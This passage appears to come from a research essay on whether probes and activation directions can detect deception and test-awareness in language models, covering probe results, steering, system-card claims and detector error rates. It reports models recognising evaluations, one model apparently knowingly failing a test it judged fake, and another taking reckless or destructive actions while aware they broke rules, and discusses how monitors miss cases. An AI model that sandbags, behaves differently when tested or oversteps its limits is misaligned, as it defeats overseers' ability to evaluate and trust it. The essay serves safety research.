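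The opposite claim is harder to support. One near-chance result has already turned out to depend on the probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that were highly effective in Cooney's setting, where earlier ones had done badly, and argues that detecting many kinds of deception calls for more expressive probes. Anyone who had concluded from Cooney's results that the activations held no usable sign of lying would have been wrong. (An expressive probe may do some of the computing itself, as Sutter and colleagues' complex maps did, so its success says less about how the model uses the information.)

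Showing that a model doesn't represent deception would also not be enough to show that it doesn't deceive people. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program doesn't need to represent the concept of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a separate search. Similarly, a model could systematically mislead people without representing deception internally, though Smith and colleagues think the chess program's exact mechanism is unlikely in language models.

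For that reason they prefer to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find a matching internal state. A realist about representations can agree with them about deception. The direction would then be evidence about only one way of producing deception.

### Being tested: what models represent and what they say

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they do in ordinary use. A developer might therefore want to make an absence claim, that its model can't tell when someone is testing it. The evidence mostly suggests that models can tell, though the results depend heavily on how this ability is measured.

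Heidari and colleagues' directions separated benchmark prompts from real conversations in all six models. The researchers also checked whether the models say they are being tested. They gave each model 1,000 MASK prompts, sampled three responses to each, and had GPT-5.4 rate every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0, and for Nemotron the figure was 99.83%. A developer who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that they were almost never aware of being tested.

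The direction's score hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its highest value was no better than random directions achieved. This is only limited evidence that the direction and the statements reflect different things, because all 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark and nearly all the ratings were zero, which left little variation to correlate. A mix of tests and real conversations would have been more informative.

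Steering gave a clearer link. Pushing the activations towards the test-like end of the direction raised the average rating by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and strong pushes sometimes produced empty responses. So the direction can influence some models' answers about being tested, although its natural value doesn't predict their answers for a given prompt. This supports a limited presence claim, since a direction for talking about tests would have the same effect as a direction for believing that a test is under way.

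The Nemotron results show how easily a team could wrongly claim that a model lacks some information. At the last token of the prompt, where most people would look, the direction separated tests from real use in the earliest layers (AUROC about 0.8), but its performance then dropped to around chance. A team that checked only the middle layers at that token would have reported a failure. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, the direction separated the two in the middle layers as well.

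The presence claim also has a weak premise, because MASK prompts differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that they found the direction using pairs matched for style and content, so such features are unlikely to dominate it. Matching helps, but Noël also held the task text fixed, and different framings still produced very different directions.

To trust a good result on the ground that the model was unaware of the test, a developer must establish the absence claim. That takes far more evidence than setting a result aside because the model may have been aware. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains why it left out the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often said outright that it was in a test. Anthropic inferred that it was probably also aware of this when it didn't say so, and wrote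 of the test suite that "we do not trust it to be representative". The inference to unspoken awareness is uncertain, but it doesn't have to be right to justify setting the results aside. Heidari and colleagues cite another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What system cards claim

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on probing and inhibiting a model's internal representations of being tested, and Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers inhibiting them. Inhibiting these representations is a use test. If a model still behaves well in a test after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on that awareness. This inference holds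 only if the researchers suppressed all of the awareness, including any redundant copy in other directions.

The June 2026 cards state their conclusions in realist language. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that "the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", which is a hedged presence claim. An operationalist would want it to name the evaluations, the sample of real usage and the error rate. Anthropic adds that the awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A safety argument would rest mainly on this statement about behaviour, which "so far" rightly limits to the tests already run.

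Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A weaker claim would be that states associated with rule-breaking were active during the actions. Inferring awareness from this requires assuming that the states represent transgression, rather than risk or the subject of permissions, and that the model can act on them. The difference matters in practice because teaching the model the rules won't help if it already knows it is breaking them.

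The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses another method, in which a natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written explanation. A Claude-based investigator then uses these explanations to look for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Anthropic ran this mostly on transcripts from an early version of the model that its monitoring had already flagged, and people reviewed the resulting patterns. In one of them, the model apparently thought a test environment was fake and knowingly failed the test. This is a sensible way to find things worth investigating. But the analysis doesn't support even an error-rate claim for the written explanations, because nobody specified a concept, inputs and pass mark beforehand, and flagged transcripts aren't a suitable sample for estimating an error rate.

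In the same card, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception. This wording is well chosen because it does not rule out instances that the monitoring missed.

### Using a detector without knowing what it detects

The best answer to this scepticism is that a detector can be useful even if nobody knows what it detects. Cooney distinguishes a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what models believe, from a weak hope, that they will be one auditing tool among many. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying can still fulfil the weak hope if it helps people find problems. Cooney considers only the weak hope plausible for now.

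Reviewers can use a deception detector without a theory of what its score means, because they can confirm each flagged case by reading the conversation. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 involve deception. A detector that catches 73% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 73 deceptive conversations and 999 harmless ones. Reviewers who read the flagged conversations will find deception in about one in 15, compared with one in 1,000 if they pick conversations at random.

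The reviewers also learn how many of the flags are false alarms, but they learn little about what the detector missed. The 27 missed cases are spread over nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, about one in 3,700. Someone who reads 1,000 of those conversations will probably find no missed cases, and the same would be true if the detector had missed twice as many. If the detection rate drops after an update, the reviewers may notice that they are finding fewer cases, but they can't easily tell whether the detector got worse or the model became more honest.

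So the pragmatic answer is enough when a high score leads to a further check, when people can recognize deception once they look at it, and when other safeguards don't fail on the same cases. The detector should also add something to simpler methods, such as having another model read the conversation. *Telling FIBS* describes the evidence on this as mixed, since probes matched or beat such monitors on several tasks, but in another study access to a model's internals didn't help an automated auditor.

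The answer isn't enough when a low score is itself the evidence of safety, because missed deceptions then matter most and the developer needs the deployment claim with all its premises. It also isn't enough when the remedy depends on the explanation, as with the transgressions of Claude Mythos 5, or when the developer wants to use the detector on a new model whose errors nobody has measured. If anyone trains or selects models to get low scores, the score can stop tracking what it did before, so an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies.
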